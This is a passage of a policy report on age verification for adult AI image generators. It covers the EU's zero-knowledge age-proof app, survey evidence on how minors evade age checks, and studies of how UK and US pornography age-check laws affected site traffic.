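Cryptographers designed credentials like this around 2000, but most official documents use ordinary signatures, which are awkward to prove statements about. *Privacy-Preserving Authentication* (2025) describes how recent work at Google and Microsoft made such proofs practical for existing credentials. The EU app uses Google's method, Longfellow. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* warned in March 2026 that the method was highly complex and that other experts had yet to verify it. That warning now looks too strong, because the European Commission lists three outside reviews of Longfellow from 2025 and a peer-reviewed paper from 2026. The reviews found problems, which later versions fixed.

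### One proof from start to finish

Suppose Sofia, who is 32 and lives in Athens, wants to use an adult image generator called Atelier. Both are invented, but the steps follow the EU design as of August 2026.

1. Sofia installs the app and proves her age to an issuer. She can use an electronic ID, or scan the chip in her passport and then her face.
2. The issuer checks that the app is genuine. It then signs about 30 statements that say only "over 18: true" and sends them to her phone, which holds a key for each.
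3. She opens Atelier on her laptop. The site sends a request with a *nonce*, a random number that it uses for this check only. By default, the system also tests whether her phone is near the laptop.
4. The app shows her which site is asking and what it wants to know. She approves with a PIN or her fingerprint.
5. The phone produces a zero-knowledge proof that incorporates the nonce, so anyone who records the proof can't use it again.
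6. Atelier checks the proof against the EU's list of approved issuers and a list of accepted circuits, then lets her in. It never contacts the issuer.

Atelier now knows that an adult visited, and the issuer knows that Sofia has the app. Neither has learned the rest.

If Sofia's phone can't produce zero-knowledge proofs, the app sends one of the 30 signed statements instead and deletes it afterwards. Atelier has to accept these statements too. It can then see which issuer signed the statement, which usually reveals Sofia's country. If the issuer had secretly kept copies and Atelier handed over its records, comparing them could also identify her.

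The European Commission rates this risk as low because it would require both deliberate wrongdoing by a regulated issuer and help from the site. EDRi objects that although the design doesn't require issuers to keep permanent records, it doesn't forbid them to either. Banning such records would be an easy improvement, although users still couldn't confirm that an issuer complied.

### What works in 2026

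The Commission made three claims about the EU app when it presented it in April 2026, and all three need qualifying. It said the app is "completely anonymous, works on any device, and is fully open source", as quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Europe's age verification push raises privacy issues beyond data confidentiality*.

How anonymous people can stay depends on their phone. According to the *EU Age Verification Blueprint*, the European Commission made zero-knowledge proofs mandatory in August 2026, with plain signed statements as the fallback for phones that can't produce them. EDRi's complaint that the proofs are optional therefore concerns the earlier wording, but people who have to use the fallback still get weaker protection.

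How open the code is depends on the country. The Commission has published a blueprint and sample software, and each member state builds or adapts its own app. EDRi reports that the Danish app includes proprietary code on the user's phone, so outsiders can't fully inspect it. It also reports that several governments don't intend to follow the Commission's specifications.

Seven countries are piloting the EU's age-verification app: Cyprus, Denmark, France, Greece, Ireland, Italy and Spain. In September the Commission still expected the app to be available throughout the EU by the end of 2026, according to Reuters' *How the EU's age-verification app for children would work* (2026). Its recommendation to member states is not binding, as FPF's *The EU Commission’s Approach to Age Verification* explains, so the Commission can't use it to force them to meet that date.

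The sample app also had security problems. Security consultant Paul Moore published a video in which he hacked it in two minutes, and technology executive Dibran Mulder criticised its passport and face checks, according to Tech Policy Press' *The EU's age verification fix creates more problems than it solves*. The European Commission now concedes in its *Threat Model* that users can manipulate the app's passport check. The phone carries out the whole check, and the issuer gets no independent evidence that it has not been tampered with.

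Countries that want to use passports must therefore check part of the data on a server. This makes enrolment safer but less private, because the user's passport details and face may have to leave the phone. The Commission rates nine of 24 threats as medium and none as high, but these ratings assume that each country has completed a long list of security tasks, so they do not show how safe any national app is.

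Google had zero-knowledge proofs working on Android phones by January 2026, although Rescorla and colleagues describe the use as limited and could not find complete specifications. By then, 14 US states supported mobile driving licences in Apple Wallet. The EU plans a common mobile licence for 2030.

A mobile driving licence can confirm that its holder is over a given age without revealing a birth date. But *An Architecture for Distributed Digital Identities in the Physical World* (2025) points out that the international standard also allows an online mode, in which the site gets the answer directly from the licensing authority. The authority then learns about each check, so this mode fails the second goal. Apple's version avoids this problem by keeping batches of credentials on the phone, but the state that issued them could still identify a user with the site's help.

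Image generators could soon use these systems to check age. Burt reports in *EU Commission proposes broad scope for tiered age assurance* (2026) that the Kids Act, which the Commission proposed in September 2026, would extend age checks to AI services and make EU digital wallets the long-term method. But Bednar, a critic of the app, warns in *EU Age Control* (2026) that platforms don't have to use the private option. A good wallet does little to protect an adult's privacy if the generator accepts only a photograph of a passport. Rescorla and colleagues recommend letting users choose among the available checks instead of making them try each one in a fixed order.

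### One credential, many minors

According to TechRadar's *First your age, next your identity*, Moore doubts that the EU design will work but doesn't dispute its privacy. Privacy can make misuse harder to detect. A checking company that sees the same passport 500 times in a day can block it, but 500 zero-knowledge proofs from one credential look just like proofs from 500 different adults. Rescorla and colleagues therefore consider a stolen key more damaging in a zero-knowledge system than in an ordinary one.

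*Device binding* makes credentials harder to copy. The phone keeps the credential's private key in a secure chip that never releases it, so an adult would have to break the chip to move the credential to another phone. This has little effect on privacy if each credential has its own key, but sites could track a user whose credentials all shared one. The EU app uses the chip on any phone that has one, but it also works on older phones without one, because the Commission judged that excluding their owners would be worse.

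A secure chip doesn't help if an adult enrols on a minor's phone. The minor then has about 30 proofs that work for up to three months and can use them with their own PIN. The adult can do this remotely in countries where the electronic ID relies on codes that people can share.

*Rate limits* restrict how many proofs one adult can give away. If an issuer allows each person one batch of about 30 single-use proofs a month, a dishonest adult can pass on only that many. Those could get 30 minors into a site that checks age only when they open an account, but would last one minor only about a month on a site that checks every day. To enforce the limit, the issuer has to record who collected a batch and when, which shows who uses such proofs most.

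The phone could also enforce a limit without identifying anyone, by attaching a tag to each zero-knowledge proof:

tag = F(secret key, date, counter)

The function F produces tags that look random, and the proof also shows that the counter is between, say, 1 and 5. A sixth proof on the same day therefore has to repeat a tag, and a site that has seen that tag before can refuse it. Tags that aren't repeats look unrelated, so they don't link visits. To apply the limit across all sites, the sites would need a shared list of used tags.

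Rescorla and colleagues call methods of this kind comparatively new and untested. The daily limit on proofs is also hard to set. Five a day may be too few for an adult who uses several restricted services, but an adult who gave all five away every day could still get 150 minors past a one-off check in a month.

*Repeat authentication* requires the user to enter a PIN or scan their face or finger before each proof. A fingerprint scan requires the finger's owner to be present, unlike a PIN, which anyone can share. But Rescorla and colleagues found that Apple's Touch ID does not check whether the fingerprint belongs to the person on the licence. An adult could therefore load their own licence onto a minor's phone, and the minor could approve every request with their own fingerprint.

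A service could prevent this by comparing the user's face with the document photo at every check. The Commission rejected the idea as too invasive for a yes-or-no question about age. It chose instead to make people prove their age to the issuer again at least every three months, which limits how long a lent proof lasts. But each renewal would put Sofia through another identity check, giving her data another chance to leak.

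Making proof of age more private also removes one reason for adults not to share it. Rescorla and colleagues point out that an adult who lends someone a full mobile driving licence risks letting the borrower impersonate them elsewhere. A proof that reveals only that its holder is over 18 doesn't carry that risk.

The Commission says it aims to prevent remote or large-scale sharing, and it accepts that a willing adult can always help a minor in the same room. That risk is easier to accept for a pornography site than for a tool that can make fake nude images of classmates.

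### What the proof leaves exposed

A zero-knowledge proof hides Sofia's identity only during the age check. Atelier still sees her network address, which her internet provider can connect to her household. If she logs in with a Google account, the site may get her email address. If she pays by card, the payment company knows her name. An image generator also receives her requests and any photographs she uploads, which could identify her more easily than the age check would.

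Timing can also reveal Sofia's identity. Suppose she enrols at 21:02 and a proof reaches Atelier at 21:04. If only a few people enrolled in those minutes, the issuer and the site could guess that the proof was hers. She can avoid this by enrolling days before she needs a proof. EDRi also warns that the app's servers could record when people use it, and objects to the blueprint's recommendation that the same organisation issue the proofs and provide the app.

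A site can ask for more than it needs. It might ask someone with a mobile driving licence for a name and address as well as an age, and many people would probably approve the request just to get in. The EU's age credential contains only the age statement, so the app can't disclose more. Governments can still demand more by law. According to EDRi, Belgium is considering requiring people to give their legal identity before using social media, and Austria is considering the same for video-sharing platforms.

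### Phone makers and people left out

Apple decides which sites can request data from a licence in Apple Wallet. Each site has to register, state which facts it wants and explain why, and the phone blocks requests for anything else. This limits what sites can learn about users, but it also lets Apple refuse a site entirely. Apple bans pornography from its app store, and Rescorla and colleagues could not establish whether it would also refuse pornography sites that want to check age. Apple could refuse adult image generators too.

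The EU app has no register of sites allowed to request proof of age, so any site can ask for it. A fake site could trick a user into sending a proof, but it would learn only that somebody is over 18.

Mobile licences also depend on secure chips from a small number of approved manufacturers, which excludes people who choose phones outside Apple's and Google's control. Issuers can refuse to renew a credential, and if many services required one, a person who lost it could lose access to all of them or have to use less private checks.

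People without documents are the hardest to include. In the United States, adults aged 18 to 29, people on low incomes and non-white adults are the most likely to lack a driver's licence. Young adults are also the most likely to need a document after a face scan.

Reuters notes that banks and post offices could issue the EU's proofs, which may help people who have no passport but can prove their age in another way. They would still need a suitable phone. *The limits of zero-knowledge for age-verification*, research from the browser company Brave by Celi, Den Hartog and Haddadi, warns that credentials from central authorities can exclude people however good the cryptography is. A site can check these people's ages with a face scan on a company's server or a credit card, but they then have to trust that company with data Sofia never had to give Atelier.

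## How do minors get past age checks?

Minors most often get past an age check by entering a false birth date. Far fewer say they have bypassed a face scan or identity check, and many don't need to, because they can choose a service that has neither. This evidence comes mostly from British surveys about games, social media and pornography sites, none of which asked about image generators.

### What children say they have done

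The most detailed survey is BMG Research's *Children's circumvention behaviours online* (2026), which the British government commissioned. In May 2026, 39% of 2,299 children aged 11 to 17 said they had got around at least one age check, and another 14% said they had tried and failed. The table gives percentages of all the children surveyed, and a child could appear in several rows. Figures marked "about" combine two of the survey's percentages.

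| What children had done | Share of all aged 11–17 |
|---|---|
| Chosen a service because it had no check | 37% |
| Chosen a service because its check was easy to get around | 34% |
| Pretended to be someone else | 24% |
| – with a false birth date | about 11% |
| – with a parent's or relative's identity details | about 3% |
| – with someone else's identification | about 1% |
| – with an altered image or a disguise | about 1% |
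| Made it look as though they were in another country | 10% |

Ofcom's annual media survey found a much lower figure than BMG Research did. In it, 16% of teenagers aged 13 to 17 knew how to get around a check, but only 5% had done so in the past year. Most of the gap comes from the wording of the questions. Ofcom's examples of checks were credit card details, photo ID and face scans, while BMG also counted tick boxes and birth dates and set no time limit. Borrowed identities and disguises also add up to about 5% of children in BMG's survey, so the two surveys roughly agree about the stronger checks.

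Both figures rely on children admitting to something they aren't supposed to do. Most of BMG's respondents took over the device from a parent who had answered first. Later in the questionnaire, after a reminder that nobody would see their individual answers, 4% of all the children said they had changed their apparent location to pass a check, although they had not previously reported ever using a VPN. Some may have been hiding their VPN use until then, and others may only have changed a region setting, which doesn't require a VPN. Boasting could inflate the figures, but Ofcom thinks under-reporting is more likely.

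### Borrowing an adult's papers or face

To spoof a stronger check, a minor needs someone else's evidence, such as an adult's identity document, bank card or face. In BMG's survey, 4% of all children said a parent had actively helped them get around a check. An older sibling or friend can also help, and a child who shares an account with an adult may be treated as an adult because the adult has already passed the check.

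A minor who passes an age check once can keep access for a long time, because most of the services Ofcom studied don't routinely repeat the check. Rescorla and colleagues point out that, as with a lent digital credential, a service could prevent this only by verifying the user's face or fingerprint every time.

Few parents would knowingly help a child use a nudification service. But a parent could easily scan their own face to give a child full access to a general assistant for homework, without realising that the adult version also makes sexual images.

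Some minors have tried to pass age checks without an adult's help. The Age Verification Providers Association, the vendors' trade body, told Ofcom about attempts using fake driving licences and computer-game avatars. In 2025 the press reported that images of a video-game character could pass the face scans on Reddit and Discord. The association says such attacks usually succeed only where a service has weakened or switched off its safeguards. Its members have an interest in blaming the services, but in at least one well-documented case a service did leave out a basic safeguard.

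Ways around the checks also spread quickly. In BMG's survey, at least half of the children who had got around a check learned how from friends or others their age, and 18% learned from online videos. If one pupil finds a weakness in an image tool's check, the rest of the class could be using it the same day.

### What liveness detection tests

Liveness detection checks that a live person is in front of the camera. Some systems ask the user to turn their head or blink, while others analyse the picture for signs of a flat surface, a screen or a mask. Liveness detection doesn't test the person's age or identity, so it doesn't stop a 25-year-old friend from taking the scan for a minor.

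Liveness detection can mistakenly accept a fake or refuse a real person. Laboratories measure how often it accepts fakes by presenting them to the software. If they try 300 fakes and none gets through, the true rate could still be about 1% (3 ÷ 300), and the result applies only to the kinds of fake they tried.

Software that stops one kind of fake may miss another. In 2023 NIST tested 82 programs from 45 developers on nine kinds of attack, from holding up a photograph to wearing a realistic mask. Some programs were good at detecting two or three kinds, but none caught them all. These programs worked from ordinary pictures and video, without special sensors, and newer ones may be better. A service should still ask which attacks a vendor's certificate covers.

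Of the 29 services in Ofcom's review that used facial age estimation, 25 said they had liveness detection. Two others used video selfies, which Ofcom considers a form of liveness detection, and the remaining two were exploring it. Eleven services withdrew a method after a user repeatedly failed it, which makes trial and error harder.

### The AVS fine

AVS Group runs 18 pornography sites, which Ofcom (2025) targeted early because of their risk and their millions of monthly British visitors. From 25 July until at least 25 November 2025, each site had either no age check or one that was not highly effective. AVS used a check that asked for an uploaded photograph and had no liveness detection, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into AVS Group Ltd’s compliance* (2025), so a child could upload a picture of an adult. Better age-estimation software would not have prevented this, because it would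 have been estimating the adult's age.

In December Ofcom fined AVS £1 million for this, and £50,000 for not answering a request for information. AVS then introduced acceptable checks on all 18 sites. The £1,000 daily penalty for delay stopped at £8,000, which suggests that AVS made the change about eight days after the deadline. In March 2026 AVS had still not paid the £1 million.

Ofcom assessed how weak the method was but did not count the children who had exploited it, so the number who got in is unknown from this case. The case does show how easily a company can install something that looks like an age check. If a nudification site did the same, a regulator might never find its owner. Ofcom can still ask a court to make internet providers block the site or payment companies withdraw from it, neither of which requires the owner's cooperation.

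### Fakes made with AI

A fake can reach the software in two ways. In a *presentation attack*, someone puts the fake in front of the camera. In an *injection attack*, someone replaces the camera's feed with a false picture or video. Rescorla and colleagues warn that users can bypass the camera and send a deepfake video on devices that let them install any software.

Asking users to blink or turn their head is a less reliable test against generated video, because a synthetic face can do both. A service can look for traces of forgery, but generators keep improving, so its detector needs constant updating. It can also require technical proof that the video came from a real camera. This is easier on phones, where Apple and Google control most of the software, than on desktop computers. A service could therefore accept face scans only from phones, but that would shut out adults who don't have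 a suitable one.

A better defence for document checks is to verify a digital signature instead of trusting a picture. An image generator can produce a convincing photograph of a driving licence, but it can't forge the digital signature on a passport chip or a mobile licence. Faces have no such signature, so AI probably threatens face scans more than it threatens well-designed document checks.

Few minors seem to use such fakes so far. The trade body described attacks on age checks as "low volume", and only about 1% of the children in BMG's survey reported using an altered image or disguise of any kind. The number could rise quickly as the tools get easier to use. Minors who want image generators may also be more familiar with these tools than most minors.

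### How many use a VPN?

A virtual private network (VPN) can make a British teenager appear to be in a country without age checks by routing their traffic through that country. VPNs work less well against mobile apps, which can read the phone's location, and don't work against services that check age in every country.

In March 2026 Ofcom surveyed 2,167 children in Great Britain aged 11 to 17. A quarter had used a VPN in the previous six months, and 5% had used one to reach content meant for older people or age-restricted features. The table compares these results with other British surveys, including Childnet's *Young people’s use of VPNs* (2025) and VPN Trust Initiative's *New YouGov research finds VPNs are not widely used by children* (2026).

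| Survey | Ages | Had used a VPN | Had used one to reach restricted material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet Matters, autumn 2025 | 9–17 | 8% in 12 months | just over 1% |
| Childnet, November 2025 | 8–17 | 21% ever | about 2% |
| Ofcom, March 2026 | 11–17 | 25% in six months | 5%, including restricted features |
| BMG Research, May 2026 | 11–17 | 26% ever | 7% |
| VPN Trust Initiative, 2026 | 11–17 | 14% in 12 months | 1.4% |

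The VPN Trust Initiative is an industry group that opposes restrictions on VPNs. Its survey, by the polling company YouGov, found less VPN use over 12 months than Ofcom found over six, so the length of the period can't explain the difference. The wording of the questions might explain it. Ofcom first asked children whether they had done various things that could involve a VPN, then asked how, which probably helped them remember. But two children's charities, Internet Matters and Childnet, also found little use of VPNs to reach restricted material, so the industry's low figure isn't an outlier.

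All these percentages include children who don't want to see anything restricted. Those who do are much more likely to have used a VPN. In February 2026 Ofcom surveyed people aged 16 and over who had watched pornography online, and 77% of the 16- and 17-year-olds had used a VPN at some time. In its general survey, 31% of that age group had used one in the previous six months. The 77% includes VPN use for other reasons, such as privacy, but it suggests that most of the older teenagers whom pornography sites' age checks are meant to block know how to use one.

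App data show a large rise in VPN use but not who caused it. According to Ofcom's latest figures, daily users of VPN apps in Britain rose from 1.2 million before the age-check duties began in July 2025 to 2.2 million afterwards. Data from an earlier supplier showed a brief spike to about 1.5 million, then a fall to 900,000 by November, so the evidence that use rose is stronger than the evidence that it stayed high.

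Adults were probably responsible for most of the July spike in VPN use, but children may well have contributed. Childnet concluded that the spike was not attributable to children, which is a stronger claim than its figures support. *New research from Childnet into VPNs* (Cawthorne, 2025) reports that 23% had started using a VPN in the previous three months. If that means 23% of the children who used VPNs, it is about 5% of all children aged 8 to 17, or roughly 400,000. Similarly, 4% of parents in Ofcom's October 2025 survey said their child had recently started using a VPN. Even if all 400,000 children used one daily, they would account for less than half of the extra million users.

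Australian evidence also points to low VPN use. The VPN Trust Initiative cites a University of Newcastle study of the country's social media ban for under-16s, which found that children tried a VPN in only 2–3% of cases. But the industry group also says that children got around the ban mainly because platforms did not challenge them properly. Children have little reason to use a VPN if nobody checks their age, so VPN use could rise if the checks became stricter.

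### Services without a check

Switching to another service takes even less effort than using a VPN. Among the children in BMG's survey who had chosen a service because it had no check, 21% (about 8% of all children surveyed) were looking for adult content, which could include violence. Most of the others wanted games, messaging or shopping, and some of those services may not have needed a check. Traffic data from pornography sites are a better measure of this switching.

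Minors looking for a nudification site hardly need to search for one without a real check, because almost none of these sites verify age.

### Models that run at home

Minors can avoid a service's age check by downloading an image model and running it on their own computer, where it works offline and without any service's involvement. A hosting site could check age before the download, but someone who already has the file can copy it for a friend or upload it elsewhere, as users did with the models that Civitai banned.

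A check built into the device could in principle still work. Rescorla and colleagues consider this fairly straightforward on phones, where most apps come from controlled stores, but less practical on desktop computers, which are best suited to running image models.

Many teenagers who play computer games have access to hardware that can run an image generator. Older image models can run on a graphics card with roughly 4 to 8 gigabytes of memory, while many newer ones need 12 or more. An ordinary laptop may take minutes to make one picture or fail altogether, and many teenagers have only a phone or a school computer.

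The user has to install the software, choose among many models and deal with errors, but doesn't need to write code. Altering a photograph of a real person convincingly takes more practice than typing a description into an app. Some young people manage it. The makers of fake nudes in Thorn's 2024 survey named DeepFaceLab, a face-swapping program that runs on the user's own computer, among their tools. It is probably getting easier, since a chatbot can now explain most installation problems. One capable pupil can also make images for a group of friends.

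For now, a website or app that offers the first few images free is much easier to use than a model run on a home computer. Home models would become more attractive to minors if those services disappeared or introduced good age checks.

### Why a gate leaks more than its error rate

An estimator's false positive rate covers only minors who take the check honestly. The share of all minors who get in is

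leak rate = *a* + (1 − *a*) × [*s* × *q* + (1 − *s*) × *p*]

where *a* is the share who avoid the check with a VPN, *s* is the share of the rest who try to spoof it, *q* is the chance that spoofing works, and *p* is the false positive rate.

Suppose 1,000 minors want to use an adult image generator whose face scan has a 5% false positive rate. Assume also that 10% avoid the check, 10% of the rest try to spoof it, and half of those succeed. These last three figures are not measured.

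- 100 minors avoid the check with a VPN.
- 90 try to spoof it, and 45 succeed.
- 810 take it honestly, and about 41 pass by mistake.

About 186 of the 1,000 get in, so the leak rate is almost 19%, nearly four times the false positive rate. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Minors who get in, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 186 |
| The estimator never wrongly accepts a minor | 145 |
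| Liveness detection reduces the success of spoofing from 50% to 10% | 150 |
| Half as many minors use a VPN | 140 |
| One in five honest minors who are refused then gets in another way | 339 |

Even a perfect estimator would let in 145 minors. The last row matters most because it is the only one in which some minors who fail the scan try another way in. If a fifth of those who fail use someone else's face or a VPN, a third of all the minors get in, even though the software is just as accurate.

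The true leak rate could be higher or lower. The survey percentages can't simply replace the assumptions, because they describe all children, not just those who want to use a sexual image generator. The calculation also leaves out minors who give up on this generator and use another one, where they can still make the images.

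## What happened when pornography sites had to check age?

In Britain, visits to the pornography sites that introduced age checks in July 2025 fell sharply, but many other sites still let anyone in. Over the following winter, 4% of children aged 8 to 14 visited a pornography site without age checks within a one-month period. In the United States, similar laws reduced the time adults spent on popular pornography sites by about 10%. None of the studies behind these figures measured how much less pornography minors see, and none covered image tools.

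Pornography sites offer the closest large test of what age checks might do on image generators. They use the same face scans and document checks, much of their content is free, and a visitor who doesn't want to be checked can try another site within seconds. The 32 services in Ofcom's July 2026 review completed more than 69 million checks in the second half of 2025, 23 times as many as in the first half. Because the laws took effect on known dates, researchers can compare behaviour before and after, or between places with and without a law. The comparison with image generators is weaker on harm, because these studies measure who watches pornography and not who makes it.

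### Tracking children's devices

Ofcom's *Children's Passive Online Measurement* (2026) provides the most direct evidence on minors. Researchers installed tracking software on the phones, tablets and computers of 701 British children aged 8 to 14, and recorded which sites and apps each child opened over 28 days between October 2025 and March 2026. Unlike survey answers, these records don't depend on what children remember or admit.

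Fifty-four of the children (8%) opened a pornography service. The share was 5% among children aged 8 or 9 and 13% among those aged 13 or 14. About half of the 54 opened only services with an age check. The others, 4% of the whole panel, opened at least one without a check and therefore most likely saw pornography. Allowing for sampling error alone, the 8% could be anywhere from about 6% to 10%, and the 4% from about 2% to 5%.

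In this study, a visit means a site was open for at least one second, even if the child saw only a request to prove their age. The software couldn't record what was on the screen, so Ofcom looked at how long visits lasted and found that 65% lasted less than 10 seconds and 87% less than 30. Ofcom thinks many of the children were moving quickly from site to site, possibly in search of one without a check. Its news release, *Age checks helping make online experiences safer for UK children* (2026), goes further and calls the checks "an effective deterrent".

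Short visits are poor evidence for that, because visits to sites without a check were short too. The next table shows the average length of a visit, which is the total time in Ofcom's data divided by the number of visits.

| Where the age check appears | Visits | Total time | Average visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the visitor sees anything | 1,058 | 5 h 39 min | 19 seconds |
| After blurred pictures | 502 | 2 h 10 min | 16 seconds |
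| After clear pictures, often of people in underwear | 1,146 | 11 h 41 min | 37 seconds |
| Partway through a video | 111 | 55 min | 30 seconds |
| No check | 1,137 | 6 h 29 min | 21 seconds |

Checks were probably not the main reason children left so quickly, because the average visit to an unchecked site lasted only two seconds longer than a visit to a site that showed nothing until the visitor passed a check. On the unchecked site with the most visits, 75% of visits were shorter than 10 seconds, compared with 41% on Pornhub, which had a check. Some of these short visits may be pop-up advertisements, which count as visits if they stay open for a second, and some children may have landed on a site by accident and left.

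The table supports Ofcom's advice to put the age check first. Children spent about twice as long per visit on sites that showed clear pictures before asking for proof of age. Those pictures are not supposed to be pornographic, but each site has to sort them correctly, and a mistake exposes every visitor to pornography.

All these figures leave out one child, who spent more time on pornography sites than the rest of the panel combined. This child made 1,441 visits to seven sites for sexually explicit manga and animation, none of which checked age. Excluding such an extreme case from an average makes sense, but it makes the checks look more relevant than they were. With this child included, 47% of all visits went to unchecked sites, instead of 28%.

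### Five children before and after

To tell whether the checks changed anything, Ofcom would need earlier data on similar children. It ran its first tracking study before Pornhub had checks, but it recruited and screened families differently for the second, and it doesn't compare the two panels.

Only five children visited pornography sites in both studies. Their visits to Pornhub fell from 122 to 8, but four of the five visited more sites the second time. One 14-year-old boy spent 26 minutes on Pornhub in the first study and visited no other pornography site. In the second, he spent an hour on 25 sites, including 25 minutes on one that didn't check age.

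The fall at Pornhub is large, and the age check seems the most likely explanation. But five children are too few to show how children's viewing changed overall. They were older in the second study, and older children visit more pornography sites anyway. Ofcom's selection also left out any child who visited such sites in the first study but stopped once the checks arrived, so these five can't show whether the checks led some children to give up pornography.

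The study has other gaps. The biggest is that it did not cover anyone aged 15 to 17, the group most likely to look for pornography and to know how to use a VPN. It also excluded games consoles, Chromebooks and Amazon tablets, and the children knew about the tracking. On iPhones and iPads, turning on a personal VPN switched off the tracking software, so the study could miss the sessions in which a child avoided a check.

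### How children find the unchecked sites

Of the children who visited pornography services, 62% had gone there straight from a search engine at least once, usually Google, so many of the visits were not accidental. One 14-year-old boy spent an evening switching between Google and more than a dozen pornography sites, often leaving as soon as he met an age check. He also searched for a video to use in age verification, apparently hoping to fool a face scan.

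Ofcom then tested what search engines show someone who isn't logged in. In May 2026, 33% of the results on Google's first page for general pornography searches led to sites that neither checked age nor blocked British visitors, and 90% of the searches returned at least one such site. In June, 54% of the results on Bing's first page led to such sites, and 98% of searches returned at least one. Ofcom warns against comparing the two companies because it used somewhat different methods for each.

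Searches that mentioned ways around age checks returned a smaller share of unprotected sites than ordinary searches did, 15% on Google and 39% on Bing. A child can therefore find an unprotected site without knowing how to get around age checks.

British law requires search engines to minimise children's exposure to pornography. Google and Bing use stricter settings for people they infer to be children, but these settings don't protect children who are logged out. Both have agreed to work with Ofcom on making sites that don't check age harder to find. Removing those sites from the first page of results would not stop children who already know a site's name, and Ofcom saw children searching for one such site directly.

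### Traffic to 21,000 sites

Ofcom examined traffic to about 21,000 adult sites between April 2025, before the duty to check age took effect, and January 2026. The figures are estimates from Similarweb, a company that measures web traffic, and cover visitors of every age. Total daily visitors fell by roughly a third after the checks began.

Similarweb counts a person once for each site they visit in a day, so a one-third drop in its total doesn't mean a third fewer people watch pornography. Someone who used to open three sites and now opens one lowers the total by two without watching any less. This could be common, because people who dislike proving their age may do it once and stay with that site. The count can also err the other way, since a teenager who tries 20 sites in an evening before finding one that doesn't check age adds 20 visitors.

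VPNs make the fall look larger than it was. Ofcom's data include people who turned on a VPN at the start of a session, but not those who were already connected. The British figures don't distinguish this second group from people who stopped watching. Use of VPN apps rose after July 2025, so part of the fall is probably people who kept watching through a VPN, but these data don't show how much.

Some of the fall in traffic is probably real. In a survey by the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a British charity that works to prevent child sexual abuse, 47% of adults said they had watched less pornography since the checks began. But the traffic data don't separate adults from minors, so adults could account for nearly all of the fall.

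Ofcom compared traffic on 58 pornography sites whose age-check status it knew, to see whether visitors had moved to sites without checks. Traffic fell sharply on the sites that introduced checks in July. It was broadly stable overall on the 17 sites that had never introduced them, and 10 of those gained visitors. If each site had been equally likely to gain or lose visitors, 10 or more of the 17 would have gained about 31% of the time, so the count alone is weak evidence that visitors moved. The size of some gains is more convincing, with one site growing from nearly 10,000 daily visitors to about 25,000. The largest percentage increases, up to 365%, were on sites that had very few visitors to begin with, so those sites could have absorbed only a small part of the traffic that the large sites lost.

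By June 2026, 64 of the 100 most popular pornography sites checked age, including all of the top ten, and another 10 blocked British visitors. The other 26 were open to anyone. The number with checks had been falling since January. Ofcom attributes this to the growing popularity of unchecked sites, but the number would also fall if sites with checks lost visitors and dropped out of the top 100, even if unchecked sites gained none.

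Smaller sites are much less likely to check age. In a sample of about 200 sites, around 90% of those with higher traffic had checks, compared with no more than 25% of those with lower traffic. The services Ofcom questioned typically paid about six pence per check. Losing visitors costs a site more than that, particularly if it depends on advertising. Sites that introduce checks therefore give an advantage to those that haven't, so a small site has a reason to wait until a regulator forces it to act.

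### Comparing American states

The American data include a comparison group, which the British data lack. Twenty-five states have passed age-check laws for pornography sites since 2023, and the laws took effect at different times. If visits fall in Texas when its law starts but not in states without a law, a nationwide change in habits can't be the cause.

Pornhub blocked everyone, including adults, in nearly every US state with an age-check law instead of checking ages. XVideos and XNXX, the next largest sites, ignored the laws and stayed open. This complicates the results, because most of the American evidence is about what people do when one big site closes and its rivals don't. In Britain, XVideos and XNXX do check ages, and adults who pass can get in.

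#### Searches

Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2026), in *Age Verification and Public Adaptation*, compared Google searches between states using a *synthetic control*. They combined real states without an age-check law into an artificial state whose searches closely followed those of the state under study before its law started. The artificial state's searches after that date show what would probably have happened without the law, and the gap between the two states is the law's estimated effect.

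Google reports searches on a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 is the busiest week for that term. The 2025 preprint of the study, Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2025), in *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, puts the average effect on searches for Pornhub at −34 points over three months. That is a fall of 51%, so the comparison implied about 66 points and the real figure was about 32. The other changes over the same three months were:

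| Search term | Change |
|---|---|
| Pornhub (blocked or checked age) | −51% |
| XVideos (ignored the laws) | +48% |
| VPN | +24% |
| Porn | +4% |

These results are unlikely to depend on a convenient choice of method. Lang and colleagues registered their hypotheses and main analysis in advance, then repeated the analysis with other reasonable choices, and the resulting 3,200 estimates agreed with the predictions. They also compared searches for the two sites with actual visits and found correlations of 0.84 for Pornhub and 0.81 for XVideos.

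The effect was similar in Louisiana, the one state in the study's early group where Pornhub stayed open and checked age. The check there revealed to the site only that a visitor was over 18. Even a check that preserves privacy fairly well may therefore drive away many users, though a single state is weak evidence.

The percentages can't show whether people watched less pornography in total. Google scales each search term to its own peak, so a 51% fall for one site and a 48% rise for another can't be combined into a net change. Lang and colleagues think overall consumption probably fell, but their data don't establish this, and searches for "porn" rose slightly. Google also locates people by network address, so it counts a Texan using a VPN server in California as a Californian. It doesn't report searches by age, so a parent looking up VPNs can't be distinguished from a 15-year-old doing the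 same.

#### Visits

Agarwal and colleagues' *Are You 18?* (2026) avoids some of these problems by comparing visits to 24 popular adult sites in five states with a law and ten without. *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* (Brown, Davis and Pope, 2026) reports that the study found visits shifted from sites that complied to sites that didn't, and also fell overall. Visits to different sites can be added together, unlike Google's search scores, so this is better evidence of a net fall. But the data are totals for each site and state, so they don't distinguish minors from adults.

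#### Time spent by the same people

Brown and colleagues had the most detailed data: Comscore's browsing records from about 555,000 American computers, phones and tablets from 2022 to 2024. Comscore, a measurement company, pays people to let it record the browsing on their devices. It knows where each participant lives, so the researchers could still assign someone using a VPN to the right state.

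Their method, *difference-in-differences*, subtracts the change in states without a block from the change in states with one:

effect = (after − before, where Pornhub closed) − (after − before, where it did not)

If time on pornography sites fell by half a minute in the first group and didn't change in the second, the estimated effect would be a half-minute drop. Because the laws started at different times, the researchers compared each of 15 states separately with states that had no block yet, then combined the results. In Louisiana, where Pornhub never closed, they used the date of the law.

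In the second month after the block, average time on Pornhub per device was 54% lower. This is close to the 51% fall in searches, although the two studies used different data and methods. The next table shows what happened to every 100 hours people had previously spent on the 25 most popular adult sites.

| What happened to the time | Hours out of 100 |
|---|---|
| It was already on sites that ignored the law, and stayed there | about 50 |
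| It stayed on sites that restricted access | about 30 |
| It moved to sites that ignored the law | about 10 |
| People no longer spent it on these sites | about 10 |

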